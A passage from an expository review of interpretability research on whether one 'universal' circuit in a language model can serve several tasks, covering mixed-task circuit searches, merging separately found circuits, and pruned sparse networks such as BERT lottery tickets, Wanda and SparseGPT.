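Rai and colleagues compared the mixed circuit's edges with those of the two separate circuits and found 28% in both, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit and 2% in neither. Almost all of the mixed circuit's edges are therefore in at least one of the other two circuits, and 70% are in only one. This makes it a composite circuit, one that contains separate mechanisms for several tasks.

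Since all three circuits are the same size, these figures are also the shares of each separate circuit's edges that the mixed circuit contains: 83% for binding and only 43% for arithmetic. The mixed circuit still matches the arithmetic circuit's score, so arithmetic evidently needs far fewer than 5% of the model's edges, at least when the binding edges are present.

However, the low share of new edges is partly a result of the method. An edge outside both separate circuits fell below the cut-off on each task, and its average score can't be higher than the larger of its two scores. Only edges with middling scores on both tasks can join the mixed circuit without being in either separate circuit. The breakdown shows that the mixed circuit is a composite, but not that the model lacks a common mechanism for the two tasks. A more direct test of separateness would be to remove the arithmetic-only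 edges from the mixed circuit and check whether it can still do binding.

### Other pairs of tasks

The researchers repeated the experiment on every pair of tasks that each model could do well enough, which gave ten pairs across three models. Each table cell gives the score on the first task, then the second.

| Model | Tasks | Own circuits | Each other's circuits | Mixed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
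| GPT-2 small | IOI, sequences | 0.63, 0.60 | −0.47, 0.24 | 0.63, 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Binding, IOI | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.47, 0.18 | 0.82, 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Binding, sequences | 0.80, 0.62 | −0.02, 0.26 | 1.25, 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IOI, sequences | 0.94, 0.62 | 0.40, 0.47 | 0.88, 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arithmetic, binding | 0.92, 0.60 | 0.12, −0.17 | 0.92, 0.70 |
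| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arithmetic, IOI | 0.92, 1.06 | 0.15, 0.04 | 0.92, 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arithmetic, sequences | 0.92, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.34 | 0.90, 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Binding, IOI | 0.60, 1.06 | 0.29, 0.50 | 0.75, 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Binding, sequences | 0.60, 0.74 | −0.12, 0.02 | 0.79, 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IOI, sequences | 1.06, 0.74 | 0.27, 0.50 | 0.94, 0.78 |

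In 11 of the 20 comparisons, the mixed circuit did at least as well as the task's own circuit. At worst, it scored 0.22 lower, on IOI in Llama when the other task was arithmetic. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-2 small, where the sequence circuit scored −0.47 on IOI and the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks.

With a size limit of 5% of the edges and a tolerance of 0.2, a universal circuit for a pair of tasks must score at least 0.8 on both. Only two of the ten mixed circuits do, one for binding and IOI in Qwen and one for arithmetic and IOI in Llama. These are also the only two pairs in which each task's own circuit reaches 0.8, so wherever the search found a good circuit of this size for each task, it also found one for both. In the other eight pairs, either 5% of the edges was too few for at least one of the tasks alone, or EAP-IG chose the wrong edges.

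The search certainly did not find the best circuits. In Qwen, the circuit found from binding and sequence prompts scored 1.25 on binding, while the circuit found from binding prompts alone scored 0.80. However, a circuit that scores that far above 1 does not closely match the full model.

### Proportions and search methods

The two tasks don't have to be equally common in the mixture. The researchers varied the proportions in steps of a tenth, and in Llama the mixed circuits scored close to the separate circuits across most of the range. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the IOI circuit's score when 30% of the prompts were IOI, and matched it at 40%. In an earlier version of the paper, replacing a tenth of the binding prompts with sums raised the Llama circuit's arithmetic score from 0.06 to 0.87.

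The search method matters more. With plain EAP, the pattern appeared in seven of nine pairs. One exception was arithmetic with binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on binding. It contained 73% of the edges in the circuit EAP found for binding alone, which had scored 0.49. The other exception was binding with IOI in Llama, where the separate circuits already transferred to some extent and mixing added little.

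Many of EAP's circuits did badly even on their own tasks. The researchers also tried a slower method that directly measures the effect of ablating each edge. It was practical only for IOI and sequences in GPT-2 small, where the mixed circuit scored 0.84 and 0.46, while the separate circuits scored −0.15 and 0.14 on each other's tasks. So EAP-IG isn't the only method that finds composite circuits, though mixing tasks doesn't always produce one.

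### Variants of one task

If a search can combine two mechanisms from two tasks, it could also combine two mechanisms within a single task without anyone noticing. To look for this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Some IOI prompts had three people instead of two, and some named the people "Person X" and "Person Y". Entity binding lists varied in length and in the position of the box the prompt asks about. They found a separate circuit for each variant, again with 5% of the edges, and ran each circuit on other variants of the same task.

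They counted a transfer as a failure only if the borrowed circuit scored clearly below the variant's own circuit. To set a threshold for each variant, they resampled its 200 test prompts twice, with repeats allowed, and compared its circuit's scores on the two samples. They did this 2,000 times and set the threshold at the difference that only 5% of the comparisons exceeded. The median threshold was 5.6 points. A borrowed circuit failed if its shortfall was larger than both variants' thresholds.

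Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7. So in 129 pairs, at least one of the two circuits performed about as well on both variants as each variant's own circuit did.

One-way transfer can mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and more. In Llama, the circuit for IOI with three people scored 0.98 on prompts with two people, but the two-person circuit scored 0.57 on prompts with three. Both circuits have the same number of edges, so size can't explain the difference, though it might for the hypernymy circuit in GPT-2 small. A plausible reason is that prompts with three people use more of the mechanism, so the search finds more of it.

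A circuit's failure on another variant of the task can also mean that one of the searches went badly. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of three boxes scored 0.47 on lists of five, where the five-box circuit scored 0.98. But the three-box circuit also scored only 0.41 on its own prompts, where the five-box circuit scored 1.15, so the model may treat both lists in the same way. For this reason, the researchers count only failure in both directions as evidence that two variants may use different mechanisms.

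Four of the seven pairs that failed in both directions are IOI variants. In all three models, the circuit for prompts with names failed on prompts with letters, and vice versa. In Llama, the same happened with prompts about three people and prompts about two people with an extra sentence. The other three pairs are binding prompts that differ in which box they ask about, and each pair involves the last box in the list. No pair of arithmetic or sequence variants failed in both directions.

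Even these failures were partial. The borrowed circuits scored between 0.39 and 0.96, far better than the arithmetic circuit did on binding. Their edges overlapped by 0.30 to 0.48, compared with 0.58 for circuits from two halves of the same variant's data, which suggests that the variants differ by more than sampling chance. But the threshold for failure reflects only the choice of test prompts, and a new search on different prompts from the same variant might also return a circuit with a lower score. One of the seven pairs exceeded the threshold by less than a point in one direction.

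### Two ways of doing IOI

The order of the names in an IOI prompt can be used to study different mechanisms within one task. The recipient can come first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", or second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave". *Interpretability in the Wild* described one circuit for both orders. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt the model got right, out of 3,000 prompts that covered both orders and 15 wordings.

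The method starts from the components that directly affect the logit of the correct name. For each attention head among them, it looks for the earlier outputs that make the head attend to a particular word. It removes the most influential ones in turn until the head's attention to that word drops below a threshold, then repeats this for the earlier heads. It also records the direction of each signal, meaning which part of an earlier component's output the head responds to.

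In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order of the names. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they grouped mainly by wording. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which *Interpretability in the Wild* had identified as a name mover, appears in both groups but receives markedly different signals in each. When the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark that name as the second item in a parallel pair, and the name mover attends to the mark. When the recipient comes first, that mark would point to the wrong name, and the head depends on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had also reported subtle differences between the two orders,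 in circuits built from learned features.

One circuit can still handle both orders. When Rai and colleagues measured each edge's effect directly in GPT-2 small, the circuit for prompts with the recipient second scored 0.94 on those prompts and 0.93 on prompts with the recipient first. Franco and colleagues also found that their two groups were less distinct when they compared only edges and ignored signal directions, which suggests that the two mechanisms share some edges.

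### Grouping prompts by the edges they use

Rai and colleagues propose a method called data-driven circuit discovery to separate mechanisms that a single search would combine. For each prompt, they score every edge and record which edges account for 99% of the total score. They then use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar sets of edges, without using task labels. Finally, they run a circuit search on each group.

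When the algorithm grouped prompts from a mixture of several tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In Llama, it sorted 13 variants of four tasks into 11 groups. Each group's circuit worked well on its own task and scored close to zero on the others. In GPT-2 small, circuits from random groups of prompts did about equally well on all the prompts. This is the result to expect from the mixing experiment, since each random group was a mixture of tasks.

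Within a task, the results are more mixed. In all three models, the algorithm perfectly separated IOI prompts with names from those with letters, which fits the finding that their circuits don't transfer. But in Llama it also perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, even though the circuit for each kind works as well on the other kind as that kind's own circuit does. The algorithm can therefore put prompts in different groups even when one circuit is enough for both groups. The researchers also had to supply the number of groups, because their automatic rule produced about ten groups for sets of only two or three variants.

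Sometimes the groups matched the variants no better than random groups would. Binding prompts with commas and those with full stops were spread equally over the groups, as were different kinds of repeated sequences in Qwen. Random grouping also did about as well on a measure that scores each test prompt using the circuit that performs best on it. An earlier version of the paper reports that in GPT-2 small, the seven circuits from data-driven discovery averaged 0.86 on this measure, compared with 0.64 for a single circuit. But any set of seven circuits has an advantage over one on this measure, and seven circuits with 5% of the edges each could together contain up to 35% of the model's edges.

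### One circuit with several mechanisms

The number of mechanisms in a circuit can't be determined from its score on several tasks. A composite circuit, which combines separate mechanisms for different tasks, can be universal, so the existence of a universal circuit doesn't show that the model solves the tasks in a common way. A composite circuit would still be useful for making a smaller model, but it would not give researchers a single explanation that covers every task.

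The mixing experiment also covers only two tasks at a time. The researchers did run EAP-IG on a mixture of all four tasks in Llama, to compare it with their own method, but they report the result as an average over the mixture, which could hide a failure on one task. With arithmetic and binding, 70% of the mixed circuit's edges belonged to only one task's circuit. If further tasks add as many edges of their own, a 5% limit will soon be too small to fit them all.

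## Merging circuits that were found separately

Researchers have to repeat a joint search whenever they add a task. Finding one circuit per task and then combining them would be easier, but this works only if the circuits don't interfere with one another when they run together.

### How a union can do worse than its parts

The simplest way to combine two circuits is to take the union of their masks. The union has a one for every part that either circuit keeps and a zero for the rest.

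The union of two circuits may fail at a task that one of them does well, even though it contains all of both circuits. Each circuit works with the rest of the model ablated, and the union turns some of those ablated parts back on. These parts add their outputs to the same residual stream, which changes the inputs to later components.

Merging two circuits can produce one that fails on a task that one of them performed well, which is called interference. Suppose the correct answer to an indirect object identification (IOI) prompt is "Mary" rather than "John", and that head A adds 3 to the lead of "Mary" over "John", head B subtracts 4, and head C adds 4. "Mary" leads by 3 in both the full model and a circuit that contains only head A. If the circuit for another task contains head B but not head C, "John" leads by 1 in the union. Adding head C would restore the correct answer, so a circuit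 can get worse and then better as parts are added.

A joint search can avoid some of these conflicts because it scores every part on both tasks, while a separate search scores parts on only one task and can keep a part that harms the other. The circuits that Rai and colleagues found from mixed prompts usually did fairly well on both tasks.

### Ten operations on strings

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) tested unions of circuits in a small transformer they had trained from scratch to edit strings of symbols. The model has about 58 million parameters, with six layers that process the input and six that produce the output. Each prompt names an operation and gives the symbols to apply it to.

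Six of the ten operations act on a single string. Copy leaves it unchanged, echo writes the last symbol again, and repeat writes the whole string twice. Reverse puts the symbols in the opposite order, swap exchanges the first and last symbols, and shift moves the first symbol to the end. The other four take two strings and join them in either order or delete one. The model got at least 94% of outputs exactly right on eight operations, and about 84% on the two that join strings.

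The researchers built circuits from the individual numbers in the outputs of the attention and MLP modules. For each operation, they trained a mask to keep as few of these numbers as possible while holding the circuit's output close to the full model's. They replaced the rest with averages over prompts for the same operation. The circuits kept from 13% of the numbers, for copy, to 39%, for prepend, which writes the second string before the first.

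Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap and shift overlapped by 0.36 to 0.42, whereas random circuits of their size would overlap by about 0.09. Some of the overlap above chance arises because the circuits for single strings keep few numbers in most of the modules that write the output, and are concentrated in the attention that brings in information from the input.

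Again, more overlap did not always mean better transfer. The reverse, swap and shift circuits did worse on one another's operations than several pairs with less overlap. The repeat circuit copied strings correctly 90% of the time, but the copy circuit could not repeat them. Unlike the cross-task tests described earlier, these tests kept the ablated parts at their averages from the circuit's own operation. Those averages carried some information about the old task into the new one, which may have made transfer harder.

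The researchers also measured how closely a circuit's predictions matched the full model's, with 1 meaning identical. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap when they averaged over the whole output, but only 0.01 at the positions where copy and swap require different symbols, because it kept copying.

The large prepend circuit's performance depends heavily on how it is measured. Averaged over whole outputs, it scored at least 0.86 on all four operations that take two strings, so with a tolerance of 0.2 it would count as universal for them. But one wrong symbol makes an output incorrect, and the circuit got the whole output right 88% of the time when deleting the second string, 73% on prepend itself, 64% when joining the strings in the other order, and 41% when deleting the first string.

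### Abilities gained and lost

Mondorf and colleagues then took unions of pairs of circuits. The table shows how often each circuit or union got the whole output right.

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse | Swap | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% | 21% | 1% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 94% | 7% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% |
| Repeat and reverse | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
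| Swap and reverse | 57% | 2% | 0% | 45% | 60% | 33% |

The union of the repeat and reverse circuits could echo, which neither circuit could do alone, but it lost almost all ability to reverse. The union of swap and reverse gained some ability to shift but got much worse at both of its original operations. The union of swap and repeat also gained some ability at new operations, with 56% accuracy on reverse and 31% on shift. The union of shift and echo kept only about half of the original circuits' accuracy on their own operations.

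None of the three unions with reverse or echo just described would be a good circuit for both of its operations. Interference between the circuits may not be the only cause. The researchers had to use one set of averages for everything outside a union, and they used those from the first circuit's operation. In both unions in the table, the second operation, reverse, lost more accuracy than the first, and the averages from repeat or swap could account for some of that loss. With zero ablation, the order of the two circuits would make no difference.

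Mondorf and colleagues suggest that a union may shift the model's activations towards those of a different operation the model has learned. The gains could also come from the union's size. The repeat and reverse circuits together contain about 28% of the numbers, compared with 20% and 16% separately, and the full model can echo almost perfectly.

### Pairs of grammar circuits in GPT-2

Unions did much better in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DiscoGP. The researchers used six tasks in which GPT-2 small chooses between two forms of a word. Two tasks concern reflexive pronouns, such as "herself" or "himself" after "Katherine can't help". The other four concern nouns, such as "sketch" or "sketches" after "Raymond is selling this", with variants that add an adjective or use nouns with irregular plurals.

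Each circuit has one mask for edges and another for individual weights, and everything outside the circuit is set to zero. On average, the circuits for the six tasks kept 2% to 6% of the edges and less than 2% of the weights. The researchers merged every pair of circuits by taking the union of their edge masks and the union of their weight masks, then tested each merged circuit on both of its tasks.

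The union's accuracy in the 30 tests ranged from 80.3% to 100%, where guessing would give 50%. Its average was 93.3%, compared with 96.8% for the separate circuits. It did worse than the task's own circuit in 26 tests, so interference was common, but it was usually mild.

The union of the circuit for choosing "herself" or "themselves" and the circuit for irregular nouns produced both the best and the worst result. Accuracy on irregular nouns rose from 95.3% to 100%, but accuracy on pronouns fell from 100% to 80.3%. Since everything outside the union was zero in both tests, different replacement values can't explain the difference. The noun circuit must contain parts that interfere with the pronoun task, and the pronoun circuit seems to contain parts that help with nouns.

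These results are the best evidence that one can join separately found circuits in a language model. They are easier to achieve than the string-editing results because a circuit only has to rank the right word above one wrong word, as in IOI, while a string-editing circuit has to produce a whole sequence. All six tasks involve grammatical agreement, and the researchers report unions of only two circuits at a time. Joining a grammar circuit to one for IOI or factual recall would be a harder test.

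Mondorf and colleagues formed unions of circuits from a model they had trained. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles programs into transformer weights, only to check that their search could recover known circuits. Yu and colleagues, however, describe these experiments as limited to toy models generated with Tracr, and call their own result the first successful composition of circuits "in the wild".

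### Thirty-nine circuits in a speech model

*CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) merged far more circuits. It used HuBERT, a transformer that turns recorded speech into vectors, so its results are only indirect evidence about language models. In the recordings, 20 English speakers said syllables of one consonant and one vowel, in either order.

The researchers used DiscoGP to find 39 circuits, one for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit detects whether its phoneme, a single speech sound, occurs in a syllable. A simple classifier predicts the answer from HuBERT's output.

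The researchers chose between two vowels by comparing how far each circuit's confidence exceeded the threshold set for its vowel. If neither exceeded its threshold, the answer was "other". For every pair of vowels, running the two circuits separately worked much better than running their plain union. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to density domination and interference.

Density is the share of entries that a circuit keeps. It is 2% to 3% for some phonemes and 15% to 20% for others, so the union of a sparse circuit and a dense one consists mostly of the dense one and behaves like it. To correct for this, the researchers multiply the parts by scale factors, which they calculate separately for each matrix in the model:

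scale factor for circuit i = t / d_i, where t = (d_1 × d_2 × … × d_N)^(1/N)

Here d_i is the density of circuit i in that matrix, and t is the geometric mean of the densities of all N circuits. If two circuits have densities of 2% and 18%, t is 6%, so the factor is 3 for the sparse circuit and 1/3 for the dense one. The researchers limit the factors to between 0.05 and 5. The result is no longer strictly a circuit, because scaling changes the strength of the parts that are kept.

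### Merging one matrix at a time

Scaling does not remove interference, since an entry that helps one phoneme's circuit can still harm another's. Wei and colleagues therefore merge only the masks that the circuits can share safely. Each circuit has 193 masks: 144 for matrices and vectors of weights, and 49 for edges. The algorithm visits each mask once, following the order of the model's computation, and does the following:

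1. It replaces the two circuits' masks for that matrix with their union.
2. It measures each circuit's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of real cases it detects.
3. If both scores are within 0.02 of their values before merging, it keeps the union. Otherwise each circuit keeps its own private mask for that matrix.

A circuit that scored 0.85 before merging must still score at least 0.83 afterward. With this method, pairs of vowel circuits did about as well merged as separately. But the algorithm is greedy and never undoes a union it has accepted, so an early union can use up most of the tolerance and prevent better ones later.

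With 15 vowels, the order of merging also affects the number of tests, because the algorithm retests every member of a group each time the group grows. Adding one vowel at a time takes 119 tests for each matrix. A balanced order, which merges single circuits into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on, takes 59.

The balanced order produces a tree. Each leaf holds one phoneme's original circuit, and each branching point records which masks the phonemes below it share. To find a phoneme's mask for a given matrix, the system starts at the root and moves towards that phoneme's leaf, stopping at the first branching point with a shared mask for that matrix. If there is none, it uses the leaf's own mask. Two vowels can therefore keep sharing a mask even if a later attempt to share it with other vowels fails.

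The table gives the accuracy of choosing among all 15 vowels.

| Way of running the vowel circuits | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separately | 82.3% |
| Merged one at a time | 77.9% |
| Merged in a balanced order | 81.8% |
| Merged with the most similar first | 82.2% |

The balanced merge lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Wei and colleagues list the full model's accuracy as 86.4%, but this is the same as the training accuracy in Wei, Dunbar and Penn's *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026), where accuracy on new recordings was 79.8%. The merged circuits may therefore be slightly better than the full model at this task.

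In that earlier paper, the researchers also searched for circuits in a version of HuBERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about speech. These circuits still identified 77.3% of vowels and 57.4% of consonants, compared with 89.2% and 79.4% in the trained model. Learning a mask can evidently create much of an ability that the model did not have, so some of what CircuitTree merges may be the product of mask training rather than mechanisms that HuBERT uses.

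### What the phonemes share

To identify whole syllables, the researchers built one tree for vowels and another for consonants. Each tree identifies its phoneme, and a further circuit determines which phoneme comes first. The system got 64.8% of syllables right, compared with 66.0% when the 39 circuits ran separately. No single phoneme circuit can identify a syllable. That ability comes from combining the circuits' outputs rather than from merging the circuits, since the system can also identify syllables when they run separately.

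At least some phonemes share a mask for 99.5% of the matrices, but all of them share one for only 30.3%. Phonemes that share a mask may still need different weights, because the mask is a union and can include each phoneme's weights as long as they don't interfere with one another. The vowel circuits' reported density fell only slightly, from 1.13% before merging to 1.10% after the balanced merge.

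CircuitTree is therefore not a universal circuit, even for phonemes. For most matrices, the mask depends on which phoneme the system is testing for, and something outside the model has to select the mask. The algorithm found no common mask for about 70% of the matrices, but such masks may still exist, because it chooses greedily and rejects any union that lowers even one phoneme's F1 score by more than 0.02. A looser tolerance would allow more sharing but would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

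## Sparse networks meant for general use

Joint searches and merges both start from a short list of tasks. Engineers who compress language models instead try to remove as many weights as they can while keeping the model good at everything it could do before. They call this pruning, and the share of weights they remove is the sparsity. If the remaining weights keep their original values, the pruned model is a subgraph of the full one and therefore a candidate for a universal circuit, though with a much looser size limit, often half of the weights.

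### Lottery tickets in BERT

*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (Chen, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) looked for one small network that would serve many tasks. BERT is an older model with 110 million parameters, trained to predict hidden words in text. To use it for a task, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, researchers add a small output layer and train the whole model further on examples.

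The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains small subnetworks, called winning tickets, that could reach the same accuracy if trained on their own. Researchers looked for winning tickets in BERT by repeatedly training it on a task, removing the 10% of remaining weights closest to zero, and resetting the others to their values before that training. They then trained the final subnetwork on the task and compared it with the full model.

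Every task had a winning ticket, at sparsities from 40% for answering questions about a passage to 90% for spotting duplicate questions. One other task also reached 90%, but the full model scored only 55% on it and a randomly pruned model scored 53.5%, so its winning ticket means little. On most tasks, random pruning did far worse than the winning ticket. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, for example, a randomly pruned model scored 67.5% and the winning ticket scored 82.6%.

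The researchers fixed the sparsity at 70% and trained each task's subnetwork on the other tasks to test transfer. Only three of the 11 subnetworks did as well as the target task's own subnetwork on more than two other tasks. The subnetwork found by predicting hidden words, BERT's original training objective, did so on all the other tasks, and the researchers call it universal.

That claim is weaker than it sounds, because at 70% sparsity some tasks' own subnetworks already performed worse than full BERT. The researchers also tested the hidden-word subnetwork on each of the ten other tasks, at the highest sparsity at which that task had a winning ticket. It matched full BERT on five tasks, came within half a point on three, and fell 1.6 and 2.6 points short on the other two.

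Transfer seemed to depend on the amount of training data, since subnetworks found on larger datasets transferred to more tasks. Similarity between tasks made no visible difference. Overlap between subnetworks was again a poor predictor of transfer. The subnetworks for ordinary tasks shared many of their removed weights but mostly failed to transfer, while the hidden-word subnetwork overlapped less with the others and transferred to all the tasks.

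But every transfer test included further training, so each task ended up with different weights in the same positions. Training can make up for a poor choice of parts. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) pruned whole heads and MLP blocks. According to Chen, Frankle and colleagues, it found that "good" and "bad" subnetworks performed comparably. The BERT results therefore show that the weights in one set of positions can be trained for many tasks, but not that the subnetwork could do any of those tasks before the further training.

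### Tickets that need no training

There is also a mathematical proof that large networks with random weights contain universal lottery tickets that need no training. It relies on sums of random numbers. Suppose a small target network has a weight of 0.37, and the large network has 20 random weights that could together replace it. There are about a million ways to choose some of the 20, so one choice will very probably add up to almost exactly 0.37. Pruning the rest, and repeating this for every weight in the target, produces a subnetwork that behaves almost identically to the target.

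The proof makes the ticket universal by using a target network that computes a set of building blocks, such as powers of the input. Weighted sums of these blocks can approximate any function in a wide family, so each new task needs only its own final weighted sum.

The proof assumes that the large network is sufficiently bigger than the target and that someone can write down suitable building blocks for the tasks. *Convolutional and Residual Networks Provably Contain Lottery Tickets* (Burkholz, 2022) extended existence proofs for lottery tickets to networks with residual connections, which transformers also have. We can learn little from these results about a trained language model, because nobody has a list of building blocks for naming recipients and recalling capitals, and the proof puts no useful limit on the share of the model's weights that such a ticket would need.

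The theorem is a reason for caution, because all of the ability in a random network comes from the choice of mask. If a powerful enough search finds a universal circuit, part of the circuit's ability might likewise come from the search, as it probably did for the phoneme circuits in HuBERT.

### How SparseGPT and Wanda choose weights

Retraining a model after every round of pruning takes too much computation for models with billions of weights. Two methods from 2023, SparseGPT and Wanda, avoid this retraining. Both run a sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and use the activations to decide which weights to remove.

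Wanda gives each weight a simple score:

score = size of the weight × size of its input over the calibration data

Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the norm of its input, which is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values. A weight of 0.1 whose input has a norm of 50 scores 5, while a weight of 1 whose input has a norm of 2 scores only 2, so Wanda would remove the larger weight first. It compares only weights that feed the same output. Because it leaves the remaining weights unchanged, the pruned model is a subgraph of the original.

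SparseGPT treats each layer as a regression problem. If W is the layer's weight matrix and X holds its inputs on the calibration data, the method looks for a sparse matrix V that makes the following error small:

error = ‖WX − VX‖²

SparseGPT uses second derivatives of the error in a layer's output to estimate which weights it can remove with the least increase in that error, and then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) reports that SparseGPT can remove 50% to 60% of the weights from models with about 175 billion parameters in under 4.5 hours, with little damage to next-token prediction. The result is not strictly a circuit, because SparseGPT changes the weights it keeps.

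The calibration data plays much the same role as the task set T in the definition of a universal circuit. If a weight's input stays near zero throughout the sample, Wanda gives the weight a score near zero and will probably remove it, even if the model needs it for other kinds of text. The BERT results suggest that the choice of calibration data could matter a good deal, since the subnetwork found on general text transferred much better than those found on single tasks. But those results come from a different pruning method, so they don't show how sensitive Wanda or SparseGPT is to this choice.

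### What pruned models lose first

*Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective* (2025) gives results on seven multiple-choice tasks for LLaMA2-7B after heavy pruning, probably to 70% sparsity. The last column of the table shows the share of the full model's lead over guessing that remained after pruning with SparseGPT. This is the faithfulness formula with the score from guessing in place of the empty circuit's score.

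| Task | Guessing | Full model | Wanda | SparseGPT | Share kept by SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions on a passage (BoolQ) | 50% | 77.7% | 52.9% | 64.9% | 54% |
| Everyday physical problems (PIQA) | 50% | 78.1% | 55.3% | 62.5% | 44% |
| Resolving an ambiguous reference (Winogrande) | 50% | 68.9% | 49.3% | 58.4% | 44% |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 25% | 76.4% | 30.6% | 43.2% | 35% |
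| Continuing a passage sensibly (HellaSwag) | 25% | 57.2% | 27.9% | 33.1% | 25% |
| Hard science questions (ARC) | 25% | 43.5% | 18.7% | 22.0% | None |
| Elementary science with some inference (OBQA) | 25% | 31.4% | 12.6% | 17.4% | None |

Accuracy fell first on the hardest questions, though the full model was not far above chance on these. The BoolQ results probably overstate the pruned models' ability, because about 62% of the answers are "yes" and a model that always said yes would do nearly as well as the one pruned with SparseGPT. With a tolerance of 0.2, neither pruned model comes close to being universal for these tasks.

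Performance drops quickly when pruning removes somewhere between half and two thirds of a model's weights. In *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B pruned with Wanda averaged 65.0% on six tasks at 50% sparsity and 49.4% at 65%. With SparseGPT, the average fell from 65.8% to 55.3%. The extra pruning hurt some tasks far more than others. With Wanda, the score on one task fell by 25 points and on another by 3.

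This also happened in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, whose perplexity roughly doubled from 2.75 to 5.64 when Wanda raised its sparsity from 50% to 65%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 2.75 corresponds to choosing among 2.75 equally likely tokens.

Accuracy depends on which weights the method may remove, as well as how many. Some chips run faster if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. When Wanda pruned Llama 3.1 70B to 50% sparsity, average accuracy was 65.0% without this constraint and 56.8% with it. The smallest universal circuit could therefore be considerably larger under one rule for building circuits than under another.

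Multiple-choice tests may miss some of the damage from pruning. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studied pruned models that write out long chains of reasoning on competition mathematics. As sparsity rose, the models' tendency to move a solution forward rather than go back over earlier steps weakened, both where they were reconsidering their work and at the start of ordinary paragraphs. The signal to stop reasoning, however, seemed to survive even at high sparsity.

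Circuit studies usually score a circuit on its prediction of a single token, such as "Mary" or "John". A circuit could pass ten such tests and still be unable to write a page-long worked solution.

### Half the weights and 5% of the edges

The percentages in these results measure something different from those reported for task circuits, which often keep less than 5% of a model's edges. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that general ability takes at least ten times as much of the model as a single task.

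Each component contains many weights. A circuit can drop nearly all the edges and still keep most of the components, with all their weights, as Chen, Jin and colleagues' IOI circuits did. A model can also lose half its weights and keep every edge, because each component can still receive input from every earlier one.

Pruning and patching also treat the removed parts differently. Pruning permanently sets weights to zero, whereas patching leaves useful values on the removed edges, so a patched circuit can be smaller. However, SparseGPT's adjustments and the further training in the BERT study both help a sparse network in ways that circuit studies don't allow.

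The fairest comparison is between Wanda's pruned models and Yu and colleagues' grammar circuits in GPT-2 small. In both cases, researchers set individual weights to zero and left the others unchanged. The grammar circuits kept less than 2% of the weights, while Wanda's models had already lost a lot of ability when they kept 35%. The comparison is still imperfect because the models differ and a grammar circuit only has to rank one word above another.

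Wanda and SparseGPT are designed to preserve each layer's output on ordinary text, regardless of which tasks the network will be tested on. They are not designed to find the smallest possible network. A search aimed at ten particular tasks might find a network with far fewer weights, so these results are best read as a rough upper limit on the size of a universal circuit for a short list of tasks.

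### Training a transformer with few weights

Researchers can make a model sparse while training it, instead of pruning it afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer weights, usually over the first half of training. They also set about three quarters of the activations to zero at various points in the model.

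In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. This doesn't mean that ordinary transformers could do without 99.9% of their weights, because widening a model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant lowers the percentage without removing anything. The absolute count is more informative. In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues used models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights.

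They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they trained a mask over the model's smallest units, such as single neurons and channels of an attention head, to keep as few units as possible while holding the average loss to 0.15. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. An edge in these circuits is a single nonzero weight between two units, so edge counts here are not comparable with those for GPT-2 small.

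At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine edges. An early MLP block detects a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

The researchers tested whether the circuit was sufficient for the task and whether it was necessary. When they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average, the model could still do the task to the chosen loss, although they also rescaled the final logits to correct the circuit's confidence. When they fixed only the circuit's units at their averages, performance on the task collapsed.

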